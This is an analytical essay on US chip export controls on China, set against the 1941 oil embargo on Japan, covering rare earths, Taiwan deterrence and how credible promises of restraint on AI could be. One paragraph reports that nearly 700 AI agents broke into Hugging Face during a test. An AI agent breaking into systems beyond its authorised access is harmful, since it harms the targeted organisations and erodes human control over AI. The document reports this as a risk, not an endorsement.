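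In their model, the follower can still go to war without attacking the leader. It can invade a region that has the goods it needs but no nuclear weapons, and the leader must then either accept the loss or start a war with a nuclear power. The more damage the leader expects from that war, the more likely it is to back down, and a follower that expects this has more reason to invade. Taiwan is the obvious case, though its chip factories might not survive the fighting. Nuclear weapons therefore protect the United States much better than the places that make its chips.

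## Japan's oil in 1941 compared with China's chips

Japan went to war with the United States in December 1941 largely to take the oil of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Bonfatti and O'Rourke think their model explains why Japan attacked the United States rather than the reverse, since Japan was catching up but depended more and more on imports. They conclude that Chinese vulnerability is a greater worry than American decline. Whether 1941 is a good guide to the chip controls depends on how Japan lost its oil and what it could do in response.

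### How Japan lost its oil

Japan's economy grew from 15% of the size of America's in 1929 to 23% in 1940, but its ships and aircraft ran mostly on American fuel. *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (Ahn 2024), a Korean study of how an asset freeze became an oil embargo, cites an estimate that in 1938 Japan and its territories could supply only 15% of the oil they needed, and that about three quarters came from the United States.

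Washington began with a partial limit in July 1940, when Roosevelt restricted sales of aviation fuel rated at 87 octane or above. Over the next few months Japan bought ordinary gasoline at about five times the 1939 rate, and American officials found that it was also importing aviation fuel mixed with ordinary fuel and separating the two at home. Companies have responded to the chip controls in similar ways. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under an American performance limit, and Huawei stockpiled foreign memory.

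In spring 1941 two American government studies concluded that the octane limit was pointless and that only a total embargo, joined by the British and the Dutch, would hurt Japan. They estimated that Japan's reserves would last about two years in wartime and that its only option would be to occupy the Dutch East Indies. Washington therefore had a fairly accurate forecast of an embargo's consequences.

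On 2 July 1941 Japan's leaders decided to push into South-East Asia, accepting the risk of war with Britain and the United States. When their troops moved into southern Indochina later that month, Roosevelt froze Japanese assets. He told his cabinet on 24 July that he wanted a rope round Japan's neck that he could tighten at any time, but did not want to strangle it yet.

After the freeze, a Japanese buyer needed both an export licence for the oil and permission to use the dollars to pay for it. On 1 August Roosevelt banned aviation fuel and capped other petroleum products at their pre-war volumes, so the rules still allowed Japan to buy ordinary oil. But a committee led by Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, controlled the dollars and released none, even for purchases that officials had licensed. By mid-August Japan had applied to buy $2.1 million of oil, and officials had licensed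 $180,000 of it.

### Did Roosevelt intend an embargo?

Many historians think Roosevelt did not intend to cut off all of Japan's oil. In the account that Ahn calls standard, he meant to let some through, but either bureaucratic confusion or Acheson acting on his own stopped it. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, a popular version, adds that Roosevelt then let the embargo stand because he feared looking like an appeaser.

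Ahn finds it hard to believe that a president who feared a Pacific war would have lost control of the decision most likely to start one. A Treasury official's notes of the 24 July meeting record that Roosevelt did not want to exempt oil from the freeze, and that officials could change the policy from day to day without a new order. On 31 July Sumner Welles, the acting secretary of state, told Roosevelt in writing that the committee was leaving Japanese applications unanswered. When Japan's ambassador complained on 28 August, Roosevelt replied that Japan could still buy its quota, but did nothing. Lehmann (2009) goes further, calling the embargo purposeful and tracing it to a policy dating back to the early 1920s.

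The evidence shows that Roosevelt knew about the stoppage and tolerated it, but not that he had decided in July to make it permanent. A plan that an official gave Acheson on 30 July proposed stopping all trade for two weeks, then letting Japan exchange silk for limited amounts of oil. The trade never resumed. This evidence doesn't support the theory that Roosevelt provoked Japan to get into the European war, and according to Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, archival research doesn't either.

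Tokyo could not see these disagreements, only that no oil was arriving. Licensing gives officials similar discretion over chips, though recently it has sometimes loosened controls instead of tightening them. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

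### The choice in Tokyo

The United States would restore trade only if Japan left both Indochina and China, where it had been at war since 1937. Record (2009) writes in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* that Japan's leaders saw a choice between giving up their empire and seizing the resources of South-East Asia.

The maritime security group CIMSEC puts Japan's oil stockpile at about 54 million barrels, of which 29 million were for the navy. Japan used over 32 million barrels in 1941 and made only 3 million of synthetic fuel. At that rate, the stockpile would have shrunk to the size of the navy's reserve in about ten months and run out in a little under two years. According to JACAR, a Japanese government archive, the army increasingly feared that resources would run out, and on 12 September the war minister was telling students to save fuel.

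Japan was also losing a naval race. Its planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of America's strength in 1941 to about 30% by 1944, because Congress had funded a huge shipbuilding programme in 1940. Japan would therefore have had a motive for preventive war even with plenty of oil, so it is hard to say how much the embargo contributed. The embargo probably affected the date of the war more than the underlying hostility.

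Some historians put more weight on Japanese over-optimism. Monteiro and Debs cite Jack Snyder, Jeffrey Taliaferro and Record for this view, and contrast them with others who think war looked like the lesser evil. Japanese leaders doubted they could win a long war, but hoped Americans would tire of fighting from island to island and settle. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned two months before it: "We must not start a war with so little chance of success."

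These explanations fit together quite well. Japan's leaders feared running out of oil if they waited, and they overestimated their prospects in a war because they thought America was weak. Americans were too confident that Japan would not attack. Acheson said before the attack that no rational Japanese could expect one to bring anything but disaster. A U.S. State Department memorandum judged that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely to respond to an embargo by promptly attacking the Dutch East Indies. Japan did not attack for four months after the embargo, and on 8 August it proposed a summit. Ahn thinks this convinced American leaders that the pressure was working without causing a war.

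### What differs between oil and chips

| | Japan's oil, 1941 | China's advanced chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing stock | Used up in about two years | Works for years, but newer chips outclass it |
| Foreign share of supply | Over 90% | About two thirds of the computing power China uses |
| Domestic substitute | Synthetic fuel, about a tenth of consumption | Chips three to four years behind the best |
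| What conquest would yield | Oil wells | Factories that need foreign tools, materials and staff |
| Means of retaliation | Almost none | Rare earths and other minerals |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Both countries |
| Terms for ending the denial | Leave China and Indochina | None offered |

The most important difference is that Japan was using up its oil, while China would keep its chips. If China received no new chips for two years while the world's computing power grew 2.5 times a year, its share, including rented chips, would fall from about 14% to about 2%, but its old chips would do as much work as before. Without oil, Japan's fleet would have been unable to leave port. China's loss of relative power could still be a reason to fight, but no particular month would be its last chance to act.

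China also has time to develop a substitute. Its chips are inferior but improve every year, whereas Japan had no prospect of making enough synthetic fuel before its reserves ran out. Shortages of memory and manufacturing tools could slow China's progress for years without forcing it to act by a particular date.

The oil embargo and the chip controls are better compared by what they stop a country from doing than by the share of its economy they affect, which can mislead. Oil was a small part of Japan's national income, but much else depended on it. The $102 billion that Goldman Sachs expected China's big cloud companies to invest in 2026 is also a small share, about half of one per cent of China's output, but the country's factories, power stations and warships can run without the newest AI chips. The American freeze of 1941 also stopped nearly all trade between the United States and Japan,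 while China can still buy most American goods.

Record describes Japan as choosing a limited war against an enemy able to wage a total one. American nuclear weapons would make that choice far more dangerous for China, but China's own nuclear weapons also give Washington a reason to keep a war limited. A Chinese leader who hoped to take Taiwan quickly, and then make the losses from retaking it too heavy for the United States to accept, would be making a bet much like Japan's, but with better reason to think the Americans might stop fighting.

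### China's rare earths

Japan had little to withhold in return. Its main export to America was raw silk, which Washington was preparing to restrict anyway, and American women had been buying nylon stockings instead since 1940. China, by contrast, dominates the refining of rare earths, the metals used in the strong magnets in missiles, electric cars and wind turbines.

China has repeatedly used its mineral exports as leverage. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which was widely seen as retaliation for new chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump's tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. That October it added more elements and claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much as American law does for chips.

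The two governments then backed away from the newest measures without removing the older ones:

- On 9 November 2026 China extended its one-year pause in the October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.
- It also extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, to 27 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that China still bans exports to American military users.
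- The April 2025 licences for seven rare earths remain in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out. They cover dysprosium and terbium, which the best magnets need.

Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argues that China's leverage over rare earths will not last. High prices bring new suppliers, as they did after China's dispute with Japan in 2010, and export bans raise costs for China's own magnet makers. The price of one important rare earth oxide in China rose about 40% in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments. He expects American leverage over chips to last longer because each new generation of chips renews it.

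His evidence suggests that China can still use rare earths as leverage for several years. He expects new mines and refineries to matter by the early 2030s, and thinks dysprosium and terbium will be slow to replace. American defence stockpiles cover several months. He also accepts that China's threat led the United States to pause its rule on subsidiaries. A government that can win concessions this way has less need to consider war, and Japan in 1941 had no comparable option.

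### Do Taiwan's chips deter an attack?

Taiwan is the obvious counterpart to the Dutch East Indies because TSMC has its main factories there. Analysts disagree about whether those factories make a Chinese attack less likely, and about how the export controls have affected any deterrence they provide.

Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers deters China from invading Taiwan. This differs from the older idea of a "silicon shield", in which other countries would defend Taiwan because they need its chips. TSMC needs Dutch lithography machines, German lasers and optics, mostly American design software and Japanese chemicals, so captured factories would soon stop working. Its former chairman, Mark Liu, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". Captured oil fields are easier to restart. The Dutch wrecked many of their wells in the East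 Indies in 1942, but Japan had restored most of the output by the next year.

McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, is less sure that captured factories would be useless. He thinks Chinese engineers would eventually find a good enough solution, as they did with older lithography machines. In 2021 he and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machinery if China invaded. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, could disable its machines remotely, but McKinney warns that this might not work if China first cut Taiwan's internet cables.

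Some Chinese writers have treated Taiwan's chip factories as a prize. In June 2022, four months before the first American controls, the prominent economist Chen Wenling called for China to seize TSMC to protect its industrial security. That December, the columnist Chen Feng described Taiwan's chip industry as a possible springboard for China's economy. Two commentators can't show what Chinese leaders think, but they do show that some people in Beijing have thought about the factories' value to China. If China's leaders see the factories this way, deterrence depends on convincing them that China could not use the factories after capturing them.

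A sanction already in force cannot deter an attack. McKinney applies this to Taiwan, arguing that the threat of losing chips in a war deters China less if it has already lost some of them in peacetime. He adds that if China fails to develop substitutes, seizing Taiwan's factories may look like its only way to catch up. Controls would then increase the risk of war whether China's chip industry succeeded or failed.

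This is probably too pessimistic. China still imports hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year, many of them from Taiwan, and American controls do not cover most of these imports. A war would stop that trade too. If seizing the factories would not produce chips, China's failure to make chips at home would not make an invasion more useful, though desperate leaders might try it anyway. Pham and Scholten also say their case against broad controls assumes that the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expected an attack soon might reasonably prefer the technological lead.

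American dependence on Taiwan's chips is also falling. TSMC is investing $265 billion in Arizona, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026), and Washington has pressed Taiwan to reduce the concentration of chipmaking on the island. If the United States could get its chips at home, it would have less reason to fight for Taiwan's factories.

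Politics matters more than chips in China's dispute with Taiwan. China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made chips there. It shelled islands held by Taiwan's government in the 1950s, and fired missiles into nearby waters in 1995 and 1996. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises force if Taiwan secedes, if major events would bring about secession, or if peaceful unification becomes impossible. None of these conditions concerns the economy. Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, doubts that other countries would send troops just to protect their chip supply. In an interview reported by NOWnews in October 2026, he said TSMC dislikes being called a shield because attackers hit a shield first.

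McKinney replies that old political aims do not explain why China has not invaded. He thinks the harm to China from invading has been too great for 75 years, and that chips now add to that harm. This is a fair answer, but he concedes that the extra deterrence is marginal and hard to measure. Politics probably explains why China might attack, and chips could at most affect the timing.

All of these arguments predate the latest controls. McKinney published his on 2 December 2024, the day the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory. Pham and Scholten wrote after the United States loosened its policy on Nvidia's H200 but before it limited remote access to chips in November 2026. That rule weakens the deterrent they describe, because it takes away computing power that China would otherwise have risked losing in a war. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion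 and promised to respond.

### How far the comparison carries

The two cases are most alike in how the restrictions grew. In both, Washington began with a technical threshold, the rival found ways around it, and officials widened the restriction. Some also took the rival's restraint as a sign that the pressure was safe. None of this makes war likely, but the American studies of spring 1941 show that a government can foresee the consequences of a measure and still drift into adopting it.

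The comparison is much weaker as a forecast that denying China chips will lead to war. The oil embargo was a response to an invasion, and it left Japan with a shrinking reserve and an obvious place to get more oil. The chip controls are a response to China's rising power, and China's supply of computing power is still growing. But China does not know what would end the controls, whereas Japan knew what it would have to do to get its oil back, even if it found those terms unacceptable. The controls could also become more dangerous if they spread to goods that China's economy cannot do without.

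An oil blockade of China would be a closer parallel to Japan's situation in 1941 than chip controls are. China imports about 70% of its crude, much of it through straits that the US Navy could close, and it keeps large reserves for that reason. If Washington added an oil blockade to its technology controls during a crisis over Taiwan, China's leaders would have to decide whether to fight or back down before those reserves ran out.

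Beliefs about AI could create a similar deadline without a blockade. If China's leaders became convinced that the United States would gain a permanent advantage within two years, they would face the same pressure to act early that Japan's leaders faced in 1941, even if all of China's existing chips still worked. But forecasts about AI are less certain than Japan's measurements of its oil, and that uncertainty gives a cautious leader a reason to wait.

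## What each side could credibly promise

Either government could weaken the case for the controls and for war by making a promise that the other believed. China would have to promise not to use its future strength to demand better terms. The United States would have to promise not to keep tightening the controls or use a lead in AI to dominate China. A state can make such a promise more credible by limiting what it will be able to do in ten years, because its rival then has less need to trust it. Statements alone are not enough, since either government may want something different by then.

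### Giving up strength in advance

In the valley, South offers North harvests and promises, but never offers to limit its own growth. Chadefaux (2011) argues in *Bargaining over power* that most models of war also leave out such offers, although states often bargain over weapons, borders and troops. In his model, two states divide a territory in each of two periods. They also divide a stock of military resources, and each side's share after the first period determines its chance of winning a war in the second. A rising state that gives up military resources now will be weaker later than it otherwise would be, so its rival need not trust it to make modest demands.

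Chadefaux proves that if fully informed states can bargain over power, they never go to war, however large or fast the power shift would otherwise have been. If a power shift does lead to war, something must have made such bargaining impossible or not worthwhile.

The valley example shows why South would agree. If South's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.30 to 0.60, North attacks, and South can expect 10 of the valley's total value of 50. Suppose South instead scraps enough weapons that its chance rises only to 0.50, and gives North this year's whole yield. From next year South can secure 0.40 of the valley, which is worth 19.6 today. That leaves North 30.4, slightly more than the 30 it expects from war. South gives up a third of its rise and gets nearly twice what it would expect from war.

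One of Chadefaux's examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States had a bigger economy than Britain and planned a navy "second to none", so the Royal Navy was going to fall behind. The two countries, with Japan, France and Italy, agreed to limit their fleets, which meant scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Another is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which put French and German coal and steel under a shared authority so that Germany could grow without France fearing secret rearmament.

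Chadefaux also lists obstacles, most of which apply to China. A state cannot hand over knowledge, training or experience. It may lose too much by giving up a source of power that is also its source of wealth, and Chadefaux says China might not reduce its growth just to reassure its neighbours. A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival becomes weaker against the others. Domestic politics can also be an obstacle. In 1930 a nationalist shot the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after his government signed a follow-up to the 1922 treaty.

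### Could China limit its computing power?

Compute is one of the few parts of national power that states could limit by treaty, as they once limited navies. Advanced chips are physical objects that can be counted, and training a large model takes thousands of them in one place and a great deal of electricity. A treaty could hold China's total to a fixed fraction of America's, much as the 1922 naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five it allowed Britain and the United States each.

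A voluntary limit on chips would do great harm to China's civilian economy, because factories, hospitals and banks use the same chips. Like a ban, it would fail if chips accounted for too little of China's expected rise in power.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that a technology is hard to bring under arms control when outsiders can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones and it is deeply built into the armed forces and the economy. The first problem means inspectors have to look closely, and the second means a close look would expose other secrets, so governments refuse. They argue that AI is especially hard to control because it has both problems. Missile silos were easy to limit because satellites could count them and they had no civilian use.

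Verification would be difficult but possible. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, and the rules let the owners protect trade secrets. A limit on the total number of chips would be even easier to verify, because inspectors would only need to count chips, not find out what they were computing. But such a limit would also restrict civilian uses, which is why it would be so expensive for China.

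According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of the promises that the United States could make about AI, an outsider would need to check that the AI systems it has been shown lack dangerous abilities, and that there are no others. The same checks would apply to China. Methods for the first are at an early stage, and a developer could alter a system after the inspection using few resources. The second might require tracking most of a country's large computing sites to rule out a secret one.

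Inspectors would not have a reliable figure to start from, because estimates of China's smuggled chips vary widely. The controls also discourage full declarations, since a Chinese company that declared all its chips would have to include the smuggled ones, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty.

Even a perfect count of chips would not reveal better methods of using them. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a country that added no chips for two years could get results that would previously have taken eight times as many. If both countries' researchers make the same discoveries, the limit still preserves the ratio between the two countries. But if one country finds a better method and keeps it secret, it has in effect broken the limit, and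 inspectors who count chips would not notice. Similarly, the 1922 treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, so the navies competed in cruisers until a second treaty limited those too.

The limit would also have to last about twelve years to keep the peace if North expects South to abandon it one day and reach 0.60. The Washington treaty lasted almost fifteen, until Japan left it at the end of 1936. A battleship took several years to build, so the other signatories would have had plenty of warning if one cheated. Companies now build large data centres in a year or two, which would give less warning. Chips also age so quickly that scrapping today's would concede very little by 2030.

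Export controls impose on China some of the limits that Chadefaux's rising state would accept voluntarily. But China gets nothing in return, so it has a strong reason to escape them as soon as it can. Japan, by contrast, accepted a smaller fleet partly because Britain and the United States agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. A negotiated limit would be harder to reach but might give China some reason to keep it.

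### Promising not to exploit a lead

The American promise is harder in one respect. China would limit something it expects to have, while the United States would promise not to use an advantage it may already be building. Patell and Guest define restraint as deciding not to threaten a rival's survival even if AI makes it easy. They call such a threat trampling, and they see two reasons China might doubt an American promise not to trample.

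The "power shift problem" is that a penalty that matters today may not matter after a breakthrough. If AI made the United States many times richer, a trillion-dollar fine might look small. The "type shift problem" is that leaders and their aims change. A president who sincerely promises restraint will have a successor, and overwhelming power may change even the president who made the promise.

They test different kinds of promise in a simple game. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It can send a signal, such as a public pledge or a gesture that requires a sacrifice. China then decides whether to attack or wait. If China waits, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose that dominating China is worth 50 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one, that being dominated is worth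 −100 to China, and that a preventive war is worth −20 to each side.

| Measure | Example | What an aggressive United States does |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: a penalty for breaking the promise | A public pledge that voters would enforce | Keeps its word only if the penalty is at least 50 |
| Sunk cost: paid now in any case | An expensive gesture | Pays, waits and then breaks its word |
| Instalment cost: paid later in any case | Yearly spending on safer AI systems | Pays, waits and then breaks its word |
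| Reducible cost: paid now, refunded if the promise holds | Assets held by a third country | Keeps its word only if the deposit is at least 50 |
| Foreclosure guarantee: removes the option | AI systems that cannot help to attack | Cannot break its word |

The United States cannot show that it is restrained through sunk costs. In many disputes a government can show that it is serious by spending money that a bluffer would not spend. But an aggressive United States has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one does, because it will later collect 50. It would therefore spend up to 70 on a gesture, while a restrained government would rather fight than spend more than 20. Since an aggressive government would spend any amount that a restrained one would, China learns nothing from the payment.

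A large enough penalty for breaking the promise can make it credible, because either kind of government would then do better by keeping it. Since both kinds would make the promise, it would not reveal which kind is making it. A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to a rival when the country gained by it. Other states could do little to punish a country that no longer needed them.

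China will hold back only if the chance that a restrained United States turns aggressive is below China's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. In the example, these losses are 20 and 100, so the threshold is 20%. If the war were nuclear and China's loss were 90, the threshold would be 90%. If China could instead use sabotage that was certain to work, at a loss of only 2, the threshold would fall to 2%. The United States' promise of restraint therefore has to be much more convincing to prevent sabotage than to prevent a nuclear war.

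A deposit avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on anyone's anger. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it did not control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its word. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive and much stronger United States might take them back by force, although it would then have to attack two countries at once. Finding a host would also be difficult. American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf, but the governments there rely on Washington for protection and would be very unlikely to seize the chips on China's behalf.

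Taking the option away would reassure China most. American AI systems might lack the ability to design new superweapons, or might refuse to help with them whoever asked. Patell and Guest find four difficulties with this:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably.
- China could not easily verify the refusal, especially if American companies wanted to protect their methods.
- An AI system that only did general research could still produce inventions with military uses.
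- Each system may help to build the next one, so the restriction would have to pass from one generation to another. This might make it harder for developers to correct an AI system that had gone wrong.

The United States could take more ordinary measures now, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. But a bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and Patell and Guest note that a quick attack by AI-enabled weapons might meet neither condition. Chinese officials have presumably also noticed that the Trump administration maintained it did not need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025.

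Patell and Guest think a convincing American promise would be difficult, and would probably need technical breakthroughs, if China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. They think it much more feasible if China is unsure. Suppose China gives even odds to each of three things: that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that it will use it. China would then put its chance of being dominated at 12.5%, below the 20% threshold. If China were certain of the first two, the chance would be 50%, and American promises alone would have to bring it down to 20%.

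So promises of restraint work best when they are least needed, before the United States has a real lead. If such a lead opened up, China would become more certain of the first two points, and the same pledge would reassure it less. This is a reason to make such promises early and for American officials to stop talking about dominance, since every such speech raises the third probability without reducing China's ability to prepare.

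### Chip licences as a promise

Restraint in this sense concerns only China's survival, so the United States could keep a promise of restraint while refusing to sell China any chips. A promise about access to chips would have to come from the export rules.

An export licence is a weak promise because it covers particular shipments and officials can refuse the next application. Chips already delivered reassure a buyer because Washington can't easily take them back. In Chadefaux's terms, a licence is only a statement about the transfer of power that happens on delivery. But chips become outdated, so a delivery made this year would reassure China less each year unless more deliveries followed.

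Washington could use its ability to stop chip sales to deter an attack on Taiwan, but only if it convinced China that sales would stop after an attack and otherwise continue. Patell and Guest mention this pairing of threat and restraint, which they take from the economist Thomas Schelling. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales contains only the threat, because China would not get more chips by avoiding aggression in the Taiwan Strait.

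A better promise might be to sell China chips after a fixed delay. In the week of the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If China could always buy chips of a certain age, its companies could plan, and the United States would keep a steady lead in chip quality. In the terms used earlier, the controls would postpone China's progress without slowing it.

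A later president might have to keep the promise, because two or three years from that interview is late 2028 to late 2029, and Trump leaves office in January 2029. The ban proposed in the AI Overwatch Act could fit Trump's timetable, but it contains no promise to sell afterwards. Congress could in principle write the fixed delay into law, which would make it hard for presidents to stop the sales or speed them up. But there is little sign that it wants to, as most members who take an interest in chips want to keep them from China.

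### What the reversals taught

Washington's policy reversals in 2025 and 2026, including those that favoured China, make its next rule harder to believe. This may partly explain Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200s that Washington had approved, though China might have refused them even if it had expected the supply to be reliable.

China also learned from the reversals how to get relief from the controls. The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule after Beijing threatened to restrict rare earths, and it allowed H20 sales again in a deal that restored rare earth shipments. China gained nothing comparable by showing restraint. If a government learns that threats loosen the controls and restraint does not, it will make more threats and look for new ones.

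Divisions inside the American government further weaken a president's promises. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Scott Bessent's Treasury Department and Marco Rubio's State Department helped draft the November 2026 curbs. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the paper that Trump was Xi's "best option" for stopping further controls. That gives Xi a reason to keep on good terms with Trump, but it also means that China's access depends on Trump prevailing over his own officials.

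### Controls as an item in trade talks

Allies have less reason to support security controls that Washington uses in bargaining, as CSIS complained it did in the H20 deal. The Dutch and Japanese governments cooperate because Washington tells them the chips are dangerous, and their companies lose sales as a result. If Washington then allows the chips to be sold in exchange for minerals or a share of the revenue, an ally may reasonably ask why its own companies should keep giving up sales.

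Trade diplomacy also affects the timing of controls. HeadTopics cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. Asked before the Shenzhen summit about divisions over how hard to press Beijing, he told reporters that he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there". If officials believe that a chip threatens national security, a summit is a poor reason to delay restricting it.

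But refusing to bargain would rule out Chadefaux's solution, which requires the two states to bargain over power. The effect of a deal depends on what Washington gets in return. If it trades chips for rare earths or soybeans, China becomes stronger later, while the United States gets something it uses up now. Trading chips for a limit on China's compute would reduce the future shift in power, at least if inspectors could verify the limit. The first kind of deal is much easier to negotiate, and it is the only kind the two governments have made so far.

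### The AI dialogue since September 2026

The two governments have not included this bargain in their talks on AI. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that chip controls were not part of the proposal. The governments discuss AI and trade in separate talks, so neither set of talks covers both the chips and the limits that might be exchanged for them.

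Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for all AI, while China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both said the dialogue's purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, which commits neither side to anything.

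Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

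The incident channel could still prevent a war that starts because one government wrongly blames the other for a break-in by AI agents. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. If agents like these broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had ordered it, and a wrong guess could lead to a preemptive attack. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share.

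A channel like this does not address the preventive motive, because it covers accidents and the motive comes from a rival's rise. It may help indirectly. Patell and Guest think regular contact can partly offset the type shift problem, since each meeting gives fresh evidence of what the other government currently wants. Comparing ways to test models could also give both countries some of the skills that inspectors would need. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel reported by VOA that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. In his view, China is near enough to the United States to think it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. That belief also gives China a reason to be patient, so a wider American lead might make talks easier while also raising the risk of war.

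The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced one more promise. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported more vaguely that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

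Nobody outside a military headquarters could check whether a promise to leave decisions to humans was being kept. Both leaders may keep it anyway, because neither wants to lose control of his own weapons. It is one of the easier promises to keep but one of the less useful for this problem, since a human could still decide to exploit a lead or start a preventive war.

The summit changed nothing on chips, and the curbs on renting took effect the same day. Bessent said afterwards that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

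According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump reassured Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". This is a clear example of Patell and Guest's type shift problem, because the promise lasts only as long as both men hold power. Xi has no fixed date for leaving office, but Trump does, and Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections. The incident channel might outlast both leaders if technical staff ran it and, as Triolo warns, if each side could trust the other with what it reported.
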